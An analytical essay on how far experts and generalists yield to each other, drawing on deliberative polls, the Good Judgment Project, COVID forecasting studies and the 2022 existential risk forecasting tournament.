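Critics of deliberation expect the confident and educated to prevail whatever the experts say. Sandefur and colleagues cite the political theorist Lynn Sanders, who warned in 1997 that men, the rich and the educated would impose their views. Lupia and Norton wrote twenty years later that "inequality is always in the room." In a field study that supports a related worry, Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu found that discussion leaders largely drove the results when citizens of São Tomé and Príncipe met to discuss how to use their country's oil revenue.

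Pooled data from 21 deliberative polls do not show advantaged members dominating their groups. The polls took place in Britain, the United States, Australia, Bulgaria, China and the European Union, and involved 5,736 people in 372 small groups. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 combinations of group and issue. The analysis measured how often a group's average opinion on an issue moved toward the starting opinion of its men, its better educated members or its richer members. If these members dominated, groups would move toward them much more than half the time, but they did so in 45% to 48% of cases, depending on the kind of advantage.

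The average movement was also close to zero. On a scale from 0 to 1, groups moved 0.008 toward the men's starting view and 0.013 away from the better educated participants' view, with almost no movement either way for income. Individual participants did change their opinions, by an average of about 0.2 on the same scale.

Advantaged and disadvantaged members moved toward each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further. The higher-status side seems to have yielded more, though part of this may be chance. Each side of a group has only a handful of members, so noisy first answers can widen the starting gap, and that extra gap would shrink when members were asked again, even without deliberation. The movement of the whole group is less affected because chance errors on the two sides tend to cancel out.

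In Tanzania, Sandefur and colleagues used the random assignment to groups to test for influence more directly. If people yield to their group, those placed by chance with strong supporters of exports should end up more favourable to exports. The researchers found no significant influence from the group as a whole, or from its men, richer members or educated members. The estimates ranged from −0.22 to 0.14, where 0 means no influence and 1 means that a one-point difference in the others' starting views shifted a participant's final view by one point. But the standard errors were between 0.12 and 0.22, so the study could easily have missed an effect of 0.2. The facilitators' opinions had no detectable effect on participants either.

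A pull of about that size appears in the Manchester data. Participants closed between 21% and 53% of the distance to their group's starting average, depending on the subject, which suggests a larger pull, but much of this was again chance. When Luskin and colleagues separated the effect of a person's own starting opinion from that of the group's, the group's pull averaged about 0.2 across five subjects and was significant on two. Education made no significant difference to how far people moved on any subject.

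Groups may also become more extreme as their members reinforce one another's leanings. *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* calls this group polarization and describes it as a serious risk even in some democratic settings. In Manchester, group averages moved away from the middle of the scale in 46 of 100 cases, about what chance would produce. Across the 21 pooled polls, the figure was 45%. Group members did become slightly more alike, in 60% of cases.

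The critics' findings and these results can both be right, because the rules differ. A group that must reach a joint verdict gives its members a reason to side with whoever seems to be winning, and a show of hands reveals who that is. Deliberative polls require no joint verdict and take no show of hands. They also assign people to groups at random, so few groups consist entirely of like-minded members. In Tanzania, Sandefur and colleagues told facilitators to stay passive, with São Tomé in mind. An organiser who wants experts and generalists to influence each other by argument could copy these rules cheaply. However, the pooled data compare people by sex, schooling and income, which are poor measures of knowledge about crime or gas. The data show that social status has little effect under these rules, but not whether participants recognise and follow the most knowledgeable person in their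 group.

### Where the answers can be checked

Only the knowledge questions on the questionnaire have correct answers. Most items are about what the government should do, and later events can't show that a participant was wrong to want, for example, fewer people in prison.

In Manchester, the average score on four questions about the legal system rose from 53.3% to 71.4%, closing 39% of the gap to a perfect score. If the experts would have answered all four correctly, the yield on matters of fact was 0.39. The share who knew that Britain had Western Europe's largest prison population rose from 50% to 80%. Scores on general political questions, which the weekend didn't cover, stayed about the same.

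The gain may be smaller than it looks, because the questions were true-or-false and "don't know" counted as wrong. Someone who switched from "don't know" to a guess had an even chance of being right. At the start, 20% knew that Britain had more prisoners serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined, and 58% got this right at the end. Guessing alone could explain much of that rise, but not the 80% on the prison population. Participants did slightly worse at the end on whether British courts could still sentence a murderer to death, although that change was not significant.

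In a Korean deliberation on spent nuclear fuel, the share of correct answers about energy imports rose similarly, from 48.2% to 68.5%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Review Committee Concludes on "Centralized Interim Storage and Disposal"*.

Learning facts seems to be linked to changing opinions. In Manchester, on four of the five subjects, people who answered all seven knowledge questions correctly at the end had moved 7 to 10% of the scale further than people who answered none correctly, in the same direction as the whole sample. Luskin and colleagues use the final score to measure learning because a person who already knew all seven answers cannot show a gain. But the final score also reflects what people knew beforehand, so the result could mean that people who were already well informed moved most. Lindell cites studies in which people with less knowledge changed their opinions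 more.

Arguments may change opinions as much as facts do. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) suggests that people change their opinions after deliberation partly because they adopt the better-reasoned arguments they hear. That is a good reason to yield, but a well-reasoned argument can still support a wrong forecast, as happened on one question in Bolger and colleagues' simulated Delphi panels.

### Polling the elites as well

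In September 2015, five months after the citizens' event, the Tanzanian researchers put eight of the questions to 124 people from government offices, universities, development banks and campaign groups in Dar es Salaam. This group was not the panel of experts. About half, chosen at random, first saw the results of the citizens' poll.

The citizens and the elites differed significantly on five of the eight questions. The table shows each side's position without treatment, on a scale from −0.5 (opposed) to 0.5 (in favour), and how far its treatment moved that position. The yields are calculated from these figures.

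| | Citizens at the start | Elites at the start | Citizens' change | Elites' change | Citizens' yield | Elites' yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the gas | 0.198 | 0.090 | +0.101 | +0.100 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Save for the future | −0.242 | 0.007 | +0.026 | −0.187 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Don't borrow abroad | 0.081 | 0.201 | −0.013 | +0.153 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Personal savings accounts | 0.231 | −0.088 | −0.041 | −0.027 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
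| International oversight | 0.057 | −0.082 | +0.075 | +0.089 | −0.5 | 0.6 |

On saving, the elites closed about three quarters of the gap after seeing that the public wanted to spend, while the citizens hardly moved. On foreign borrowing, the elites moved further from the citizens. These are the only two rows in which the elites' change was statistically significant. On selling gas and on oversight, both sides appear to have moved in the same direction, so the gap stayed about the same. On selling gas, the citizens moved away from their own country's elites and toward the economists' advice.

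In an earlier report, *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?*, Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues (2017) concluded that elites tended to align their views with public opinion on most major issues. The later analysis supports a weaker claim, because showing elites the results had a significant effect on three of the eight questions, and on one of those it widened the gap.

The two sides were also treated differently, since the citizens had two days of argument while the elites saw only poll results, rather like Delphi panellists between rounds. Some of the elites were officials whom international oversight would have constrained, so they had interests at stake as well as knowledge. Giving the experts on the panel the citizens' questionnaire before and after the event would make the comparison fairer. It would add little to the cost of a poll that already flies several hundred people to one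 city.

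## Intelligence analysts and volunteer forecasters, 2011–2015

Between 2011 and 2015, volunteers and US intelligence analysts separately estimated the probability of events such as a prime minister leaving office by New Year. They didn't exchange arguments, so their forecasts can't be used to measure how much either side would yield to the other. Unlike most questions in a deliberative poll, these had correct answers, so the two groups' scores should at least show which side had reason to yield. However, the best-known comparison between them is much less clear than its reputation suggests.

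### Specialists outside their specialty

Much of the case for generalists goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later led the Good Judgment Project with Barbara Mellers. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, experts forecasting within their own field were no more accurate than "dilettantes" forecasting outside theirs.

The dilettantes in Tetlock's book also had PhDs but were working outside their exact area, and both they and the experts were far ahead of undergraduates. Tetlock's result therefore gives an expert on one region reason to take an expert on another seriously, but it provides little evidence about people with no specialist training. Many readers remember the result as amateurs matching experts. Leech and Yagudin, two researchers at the consultancy Arb, write in their review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) that they did too until they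 checked the book.

Specialists' forecasts were also not hard to match. Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions* describes a long-term study in which people often struggled to beat simple actuarial models, even in their own areas of expertise.

### The tournament

In IARPA's tournament, five university-based research groups each recruited their own forecasters and competed to find the best way to question them and combine their answers. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the Good Judgment Project won the first two years.

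Over those years its forecasters worked on 199 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and people could update their forecasts at any time. The tournament's Brier score added up the squared errors on every possible answer, so it ran from 0 to 2, rather than from 0 to 1 as in the scores so far. A 90% forecast scored 0.02 if the event happened and 1.62 if it didn't.

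All of these volunteers had a degree and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, although the press, including The Washington Times (2014), described them as average people. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) found that they knew more about politics than the general population. It also found that, even on questions chosen to cover a wide range of subjects, political knowledge was one of the main predictors of accuracy, along with cognitive ability and open-mindedness.

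The project randomly assigned some forecasters to a 45-minute course in probability, which taught them to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates and to watch for overconfidence. The course improved their accuracy for the rest of the tournament year. The project also randomly assigned people to forecast alone, to forecast alone but see the spread of other people's forecasts, or to join online teams of up to 25, where they could share news and criticise one another's reasoning.

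### What teams added

The table gives average Brier scores for forecasters who did not take the probability course and for the superforecasters. It covers questions that were open for at least a month, and the columns show when people made their forecasts.

| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Year 1, alone but shown others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
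| Year 1, in a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Year 2, alone | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Year 2, in a team | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Year 2, superforecaster teams | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Seeing other people's forecasts helped slightly. Working in a team helped much more, cutting the error by about 18% in the middle weeks of both years and by 29% and 38% in the last week. The advantage remained after Mellers and colleagues accounted for team members forecasting later and updating more often. The project itself reported that teams of ordinary forecasters also beat the "wisdom of the crowd" by about 10%, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.

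The experiment by Mellers and colleagues had a randomised control group, which most studies of deliberation lack, and the results favoured discussion. But besides discussing, team members learned how to criticise constructively and saw their team's score on a leader board, which may have made them work harder. Mellers and colleagues also did not report who moved toward whom. This matters because Silver, Mellers and Tetlock found that discussion in face-to-face groups helps most when the accurate members are also the confident ones.

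Trained teams did worse than untrained people working alone on one question. In September 2011 the project asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at around 20%, the historical rate, and lowered their forecasts as the deadline approached. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 and untrained individuals scored 1.31, the same as constant forecasts of about 15% and 19%. Those forecasts differ only slightly, and one surprise doesn't make the lower one unreasonable.

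After the first year, the project put its first superforecasters, 60 people drawn equally from the twelve experimental conditions, in five teams of twelve. Their scores did not fall back toward the average in the second year, as they should have if luck had put them at the top, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports the same result for the third year. The superforecasters also worked far harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question while regular team members made 1.6. Their lead therefore combines skill, effort and good teammates, and nobody has cleanly separated the three.

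### The claim that volunteers beat analysts by 30%

In November 2013, the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, citing a project participant, wrote that the project's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts with access to secret intercepts. Other outlets repeated the figure, and it became the standard evidence that generalists beat experts.

The usual source for it is an unpublished 2015 analysis by Seth Goldstein, IARPA's manager for the programme, and colleagues. They compared the project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where analysts traded contracts for points on a classified network. On 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, the analysts' market had an average Brier score of 0.23 and the project's best method had 0.15, a difference of 34.7% when calculated from the unrounded scores.

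This can't be the source of Ignatius's figure, at least not in its final form. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the forecasting company that grew out of the project, point out that fewer than 20% of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared. They don't know what Ignatius had seen.

Goldstein and colleagues' study doesn't isolate the top forecasters, either. The winning method pooled thousands of the project's regular forecasters with a few dozen superforecasters. Leech and Yagudin originally called this a win for superforecasters in their review, as the project's own researchers had in a 2017 paper. A commenter objected, and the company confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool.

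Leech and Yagudin's main objection is that the two sides combined their forecasts differently. The analysts used a market, where the price depends on who happens to trade, and few people traded. The project's method took recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records, and then *extremised* the pooled probability, pushing it toward 0 or 1. Goldstein and colleagues also picked this method after seeing the results, although they reported that several others came within 2% of it.

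Extremising an average forecast, which means moving it away from 50%, can improve accuracy considerably. Several forecasters might each give a probability of 70% for partly different reasons. Separate reasons add up, as under the upco rule, so the right probability may be higher than 70%. Squaring the odds raises the forecast to about 84%. If such events do happen 84% of the time, this lowers the average Brier score from 0.30 to 0.26, an improvement of about 14%, without any forecaster learning anything new.

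According to Leech and Yagudin, the project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts' market when they traded in a prediction market. The plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' forecasts. The volunteers therefore finished behind the analysts, level with them or a third ahead, depending on how the volunteers' forecasts were combined.

I think the objection succeeds against the popular claim, but it doesn't show that the two groups were equally good. Leech and Yagudin call pooling "likely partly" responsible, and commenters suggested other causes, including the volunteers' small payments and analysts' tendency to trust secret information too much. In *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a retrospective, project researchers found that the best polls with the best pooling were often at least as accurate as markets. This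 fits the objection but doesn't settle how much of the gap pooling explains.

Indirect evidence also favours the superforecasters. In the tournament's fourth year they had their own prediction market, and Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler report that its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the winning pooling method. If this was also true a year earlier, a market of superforecasters would have beaten the market of analysts by roughly a third, and the format could not explain the gap because both groups would have used markets. But the superforecasters were selected for their accuracy and the analysts were not, so a fair comparison would use the most accurate 2% of analysts.

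### Whether the analysts were experts on the questions

Analysts chose which questions to trade on. Some probably kept to their own subject, but one commenter on Leech and Yagudin's review suggests that others treated the market as a game or a break, so a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been trading on questions about the rouble. Such analysts resemble Tetlock's dilettantes, except that they had security clearances. The comparison between analysts and volunteers is therefore weak evidence on whether a specialist should yield to a generalist on the specialist's own subject.

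A second study, *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018), compared the analysts' market with the agencies' written reports, which are closer to the work analysts are paid to do. Five analysts who had not worked on the reports gave their own forecasts, read each report, and wrote down the probability it seemed to imply. The market was more accurate than the probabilities the five inferred from the reports.

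Mandel's reanalysis of the data, *Too soon to tell* (2019), found that the five analysts' own first forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, with Brier scores of 0.194 and 0.188. The probabilities they inferred from the reports scored worse, at 0.252, and correlated at 0.52 with what the analysts already believed. Mandel concludes that the study mostly compared the market with five other analysts, so the reports may have been more accurate than they appeared.

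The five readers also provide rare evidence of yielding. Reading the reports did not make them more accurate on average. But when they moved in the opposite direction from the one a report implied, a negative yield, they tended to move toward the truth, perhaps because a reader who finds a report's argument weak has learned something from it.

### How far the agencies moved

The forecasts had almost no influence on the agencies' written analysis. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, report that the analysts' market collected an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ended in 2020. One interviewee estimated that 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had cited the market. None of the 25 interviewees, all national security professionals who knew these programmes, had heard of any attempt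 to use forecasts from polls like the Good Judgment Project's in a finished report.

Samotin and colleagues asked interviewees what would make such programmes last, and 60% gave answers classed as bureaucratic politics. This category included career incentives, such as the worry that a crowd's forecast devalues a reputation built on knowing a subject. Officials' lack of interest in numerical probabilities was mentioned by 56%, and ignorance of how accurate the forecasts were by 48% (answers could count under more than one heading). The percentages are rough because the interviewees came largely from the researchers' own contacts. Still, the answers suggest that experts can fail to yield without weighing the other side's case.

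### Disease forecasts

Experts forecast COVID-19 more accurately than the general public did. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British epidemiologists, statisticians, modellers, clinicians and virologists and 2,086 laypeople, nearly all in the same week of April 2020. Everyone made four predictions for the end of the year.

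The table shows each group's median and the yield, calculated from the medians, that would have moved that median exactly to the outcome. The death count is official, and the other three outcomes are based on later estimates of the fatality rate.

| | Experts | Laypeople | Outcome | Laypeople's ideal yield | Experts' ideal yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 5.5 | −4.5 |
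| UK infections | 4 million | 250,000 | 6.4 million | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 10 | 50 | 4.55 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the two groups had met halfway, the laypeople's forecasts would have improved on all four questions and the experts' would have got worse on all four. Even if the laypeople had fully adopted the experts' view, their estimates of deaths would have been far too low. The experts were also overconfident. They gave ranges they were 75% sure contained the answer, but only 36% to 57% of those ranges did, depending on the question, compared with 8% to 20% for laypeople. Laypeople who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test did better than the rest but still did worse than the experts on every question.

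Forecasting skill is different from numeracy, though, and skilled generalists did much better on disease. In *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (2022), Codi, Luk and colleagues pooled predictions from two public forecasting sites in the first half of 2021. On weekly US deaths, the pool missed by 7% on average, against 10% for an ensemble of up to 48 computational models. On cases, the two were nearly equal, at 33.5% and 32.8%.

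*Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) describes a tournament in which specialists and proven generalists forecast on the same platform. From January 2019 to March 2020, 562 people competed on 61 questions about 19 diseases. More than two thirds had a health-related background, and 132 were skilled forecasters whom the company Hypermind had vetted on its political and business markets. Participants saw a running average of everyone's forecasts after making their own, so some probably moved toward it, but Sell and colleagues don't report how far.

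Seven of the ten most accurate people had a health background and five were vetted forecasters, so two were both. Only 11 of the 562 participants were both, and 2 of those 11 reached the top ten, compared with 3 of the 121 vetted forecasters without a health background. The winner was a public-health professional who was also a vetted forecaster. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that each kind of skill adds to the other. No individual beat the pooled forecast of the whole group, which scored 0.245, compared with 0.465 for spreading the probability evenly (lower is better).

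Leech and Yagudin found only one study that compared a pooled crowd of skilled forecasters with a pooled crowd of experts, an unpublished extension of the study discussed here. The forecasters did about 3% better, and researchers later found a similarly small difference in the 2022 existential risk tournament. With a gap that small, neither side had much reason to yield completely, and both would probably have gained by moving partway toward the other.

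## The 2022 existential risk tournament: who moved

In 2022 Philip Tetlock and Ezra Karger, an economist and research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, put skilled generalists and specialists on the same teams and paid them to persuade one another. The Good Judgment Project had not included this kind of debate between its volunteers and the intelligence analysts. The new Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and asked how likely humanity was to suffer a catastrophe, or to die out, by 2100. On these questions, its most important ones, the tournament can show which side changed its forecasts but not which side should have, because nobody can score them yet.

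### Participants and stages

The tournament had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts, according to a post Williams wrote with the institute. Some forum posts swap the last two numbers. Hadshar's post, for example, gives 80 superforecasters but reports AI forecasts from 88 of them, so the swap must be a mistake.

In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger says that about 500 people applied to join and that research assistants judged who counted as an expert and in what field. The 80 experts included 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. Karger calls them a convenience sample, younger than most people would expect experts to be and closer to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common.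 About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup, according to a passage quoted in the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

Participants also selected themselves. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. Some of the most worried specialists may have stayed away too, preferring to spend the time reducing the risks. If so, the two groups' views were closer at the start than those of the communities they came from.

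The tournament had four stages:

1. Participants forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. They joined teams of their own kind and revised their forecasts. Superforecasters worked with superforecasters, and experts worked with experts from all the fields.
3. The organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team. The members argued and then revised their individual forecasts.
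4. Each team read the forecasts and reasoning of other teams, and members could revise once more.

Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words. Everyone answered the questions about catastrophe, meaning the death of at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and about extinction, which the organisers defined as a population below 5,000. Each person also received 45 randomly selected shorter-run questions on subjects such as AI progress, and could answer more.

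The tournament collected private forecasts before participants had seen the other side's, as a clean test would. But it had no control group of experts who forecast on the same dates without meeting a superforecaster. Participants also talked with their own side in the second stage, so a change between their first and last forecasts may have come from those discussions.

### Paying for forecasts about 2100

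The organisers set aside money to reward accurate forecasts on questions that would resolve by 2030. They also paid the participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful, but paid no one for being persuaded.

A bonus payable in 2100 would motivate very few people, so the organisers used *reciprocal scoring* for the distant questions. This method rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Participants gave their own forecast, a guess at the superforecasters' forecast and a guess at the experts' forecast. According to Karger, only the two guesses could earn a reward.

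Suppose an AI expert believes that AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction by 2100. She guesses that the superforecasters' median will be 1% and the AI experts' median 6%. A colleague guesses 0.5% and 4%. The final medians were 0.38% and 3%, so the colleague was closer on both and would get the better score, whatever either of them believes about the risk.

The idea is that the best way to predict the other forecasters' answer is to work out the right one, provided they are well informed and trying to be accurate. Karger points out that someone asked instead to predict a random New Yorker's view on a complex question might just say 50%.

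*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on questions with checkable answers. In Karger's account, 1,500 members of the public were randomly split into three groups of 500. One group gave forecasts without pay, one was paid for accuracy, and one was paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the unpaid group. That is reassuring, but it is only weak evidence about forecasts for 2100, where the superforecasters being predicted may themselves be wrong.

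Reciprocal scoring also gives people a reason to set aside what only they know. If unpublished results have raised the expert's own estimate from 3% to 10%, her best guess at her colleagues' median is still about 3%, because they haven't seen the results. One superforecaster in the tournament worried that the scoring would discourage people from using evidence that is hard to explain or verify, and reward groupthink.

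The effect on people's own forecasts would be indirect, since they gave those separately. But someone who has spent weeks predicting the median may drift toward it, or may save effort by giving similar numbers for all three answers. Either would look like yielding in the data. Neither can be the main explanation for how the superforecasters' forecasts changed, because their median moved away from the experts'.

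Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting the two groups' forecasts, and in both groups the people with better scores gave lower estimates of risk. Hadshar reports that among the best-scoring fifth of each group, the median estimate of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% for 16 superforecasters and 0.24% for five AI experts, compared with 0.38% and 3% for the full groups. This is a weaker reason for the experts to yield than it might seem, because the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so a good score may partly reflect knowing the other superforecasters.

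### The movement on AI-caused extinction

Karger gives medians for the first stage and for the end of the tournament. The yields below are calculated from them.

| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | First forecast | Last forecast | Yield in points | Yield in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% | −0.02 | −0.11 |

The gap started at 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 percentage points. The experts moved 3 points toward the superforecasters, a yield of 0.55, while the superforecasters moved 0.12 points away from the experts, a yield of −0.02. The gap shrank to 2.62 points, a 52% reduction due entirely to the experts.

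In log-odds, the experts moved from −2.75 to −3.48 and the superforecasters from −5.29 to −5.57. The starting gap was 2.54, so the experts' yield was 0.73/2.54 = 0.29. The superforecasters' yield was −0.28/2.54 = −0.11, which is negative because they moved away from the experts. Only 18% of the gap closed. The experts' forecast probability was 12 times the superforecasters' at the start and about 8 times at the end.

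By both measures, the experts moved and the superforecasters did not yield, but whether the outcome counts as convergence depends on the measure. For a government that wants to keep the risk below 5%, it matters that the experts crossed that line. For someone multiplying the probability by the harm extinction would cause, an eightfold disagreement is nearly as much of a problem as a twelvefold one. Matt Clancy had this problem in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of faster science against its dangers. His results differed greatly depending on whether he used the superforecasters' numbers or the experts'.

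Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he doesn't want to put much weight on the result, and that persuasion was "largely a wash". The change was statistically significant at the 5% level only if the forecasts are treated as independent, but participants had spent months discussing them with their teammates. If members of a team moved together, there were fewer independent observations than forecasters. Karger also mentioned some convergence on AI-caused extinction by 2050 and on extinction from all causes. Those results add little, because someone who revises one of these forecasts will usually revise the others.

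The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, had the tournament report reviewed in 2024. It later suggested, in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, that the published journal article still lacked some of the statistical inference its evaluators had wanted. That assessment is tentative because it came from an AI model's comparison of the versions.

Very small probabilities are also hard to state reliably. The organisers asked several hundred members of the public the same questions, and the public's median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. When the organisers showed people the probabilities of some known rare events and asked again, the median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. Some respondents seem to have picked the lowest number on the list, as Karger found when he removed the lowest examples from it. Superforecasters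 are more used to probabilities and would probably shift much less. Still, their move from 0.5% to 0.38% is too small to treat as a considered rejection of the experts' case.

### The other risks

The experts were not more worried about everything. The table gives the final medians.

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 2.2 |
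| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7.4 |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.0043% | 0.004% | 0.9 |

On asteroids and similar dangers, the two groups' forecasts were practically identical. Karger takes this as evidence that the experts weren't just bad with small numbers. Both groups could start from plausible estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. No such record exists for AI or for a full nuclear war, and the ratio between the two groups' final estimates was about the same for both.

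Forecasts of the other long-run risks changed only slightly. On the short-run questions, too few people gave both an early and a late forecast for the organisers to measure convergence properly, although one participant noted that experts had sharply lowered their forecasts of the cost of the largest AI experiment.

A median can also hide large changes by individuals. One superforecaster initially put the chance of extinction from non-human causes at 0.01%. A teammate suggested that an alien invasion would count, and after the organisers eventually confirmed this, the superforecaster raised the estimate to 2%. An expert recalled persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates by pointing out considerations they had missed and clearing up misreadings of the questions, but thought the overall change was small. Karger, who followed the discussions as they happened, saw similar exchanges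 in which one person pointed out a forgotten fact and another conceded the point.

### Whether the experts were yielding to the superforecasters

The experts' median halved, but the superforecasters' arguments may not have been the reason.

Karger suggests that news could have caused the experts' fall, because AI safety was attracting more attention at the time. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the surge that followed came too late to affect it. News should also have moved both groups, and the superforecasters' forecasts did fall, by 0.28 in log-odds. If that whole fall came from something that affected both groups equally, subtracting it from the experts' fall of 0.73 leaves 0.45, a yield of 0.18 instead of 0.29. The tournament had no control group, so the size of this shared effect is a guess.

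The AI experts may also have been yielding to other experts. During the second stage, they shared teams with specialists on nuclear weapons, biology, climate and long-run risks in general, who outnumbered them 48 to 32. If those colleagues thought AI less dangerous, the AI experts could have lowered their forecasts before they met any superforecasters. Karger's figures compare only the first forecasts with the last, so they can't separate the influence of other experts from that of superforecasters.

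According to figures quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, which would leave about 39 experts and about 72 superforecasters. Karger calls the drop-out a big problem for measuring changes of belief and says it might lead people to think the study understates how much participants would have updated if everyone had stayed. He thinks the people who left wouldn't have changed their minds much anyway.

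The effect of dropout on the medians depends on whether they include forecasts from people who left. The final median for AI-caused extinction includes 29 of the 32 AI experts recruited. If AI experts left at anything like the general rate, that median must include early forecasts from people who had stopped participating, and the AI experts who stayed probably moved further than it suggests. If the medians instead excluded people who left, part of the fall could reflect worried experts leaving rather than changing their minds. The count of 29 fits the first possibility better.

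### Why the discussion persuaded so few people

Participants complained most often about the discussion itself. One, commenting on the institute's announcement, said they had never had a mind-changing conversation in a comment thread and had wanted to set up calls. Another spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and said feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning. This participant found other people's notes hasty and hard to follow, and never felt connected to a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. They thought teams of three to five would have been more engaging.

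The order of the stages made this worse. Experts and superforecasters had already been forecasting for months by the time they met. One participant recalled that the merged teams had no required level of activity, unlike the first teams. A superforecaster thought the discussion had reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks and was spread too thinly over 59 questions. Karger now agrees that he should have asked fewer questions and structured the debate more. Unlike the IDEA protocol, the tournament had no facilitator to draw out evidence and counterarguments.

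Karger says some of the conversations were excellent and some resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand. He describes one kind of exchange that went nowhere, in which an expert cited the estimates in *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

Yet poor engagement can't be the whole explanation. The institute reports that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, though they should have moved most if the problem was simply that people weren't reading one another's arguments. Written discussion can also work, as it did for the Great Barrier Reef forecasters, who used email. In a 2023 follow-up project, 22 people had far more time on AI alone, and they hardly converged either.

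Some participants thought they had little to learn from the other side. One superforecaster who followed AI closely believed he knew as much about its risks as any expert he met, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Another participant, making the opposite political point, also complained that most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of the technology. Each of them saw only a fraction of the 169 participants, and the organisers say the experts included well-published researchers from leading laboratories. Experts and superforecasters were also about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which gives neither side much reason to dismiss the other.

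A better version of this explanation is that the superforecasters had already heard the arguments. One member of a superforecaster team recalled that few people were persuaded after the merger, partly because the team had already discussed many of the theories of how humanity might die out, including those about AI. The organisers had also circulated estimates from prominent people who worry about these risks. Under the upco rule, hearing someone else's forecast should move a person only as far as it reflects evidence the person lacks. If the superforecasters had already considered the experts' evidence and found it weak, it was reasonable for them to keep their forecasts.

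Biology may have been different, because specialists there know things they can't safely publish. One biology expert in the tournament gave higher risk estimates than the superforecasters but couldn't persuade them, partly because of the tournament's policy on hazardous information. Hadshar reports that the organisers kept the questions on engineered and natural pathogens out of the main tournament and asked them in a single survey afterwards, because their funders had similar concerns. The two sides therefore never debated those questions.

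The experts were also outnumbered. On AI-caused extinction, the 88 superforecasters made up about 55% of respondents, while AI experts made up less than a fifth. Only 2 AI experts answered the question about the largest AI experiment, compared with 33 superforecasters. One superforecaster suspected mild peer pressure against the experts' position. The Delphi studies found that dissenters tend to join a large majority, so being outnumbered could help explain why the experts moved toward the superforecasters. But 55% is well below the 75% majority at which clinicians began to follow the group, and being outnumbered doesn't explain why the superforecasters moved away from the experts. They may have done so because they spent their second stage talking to people who mostly shared their scepticism.

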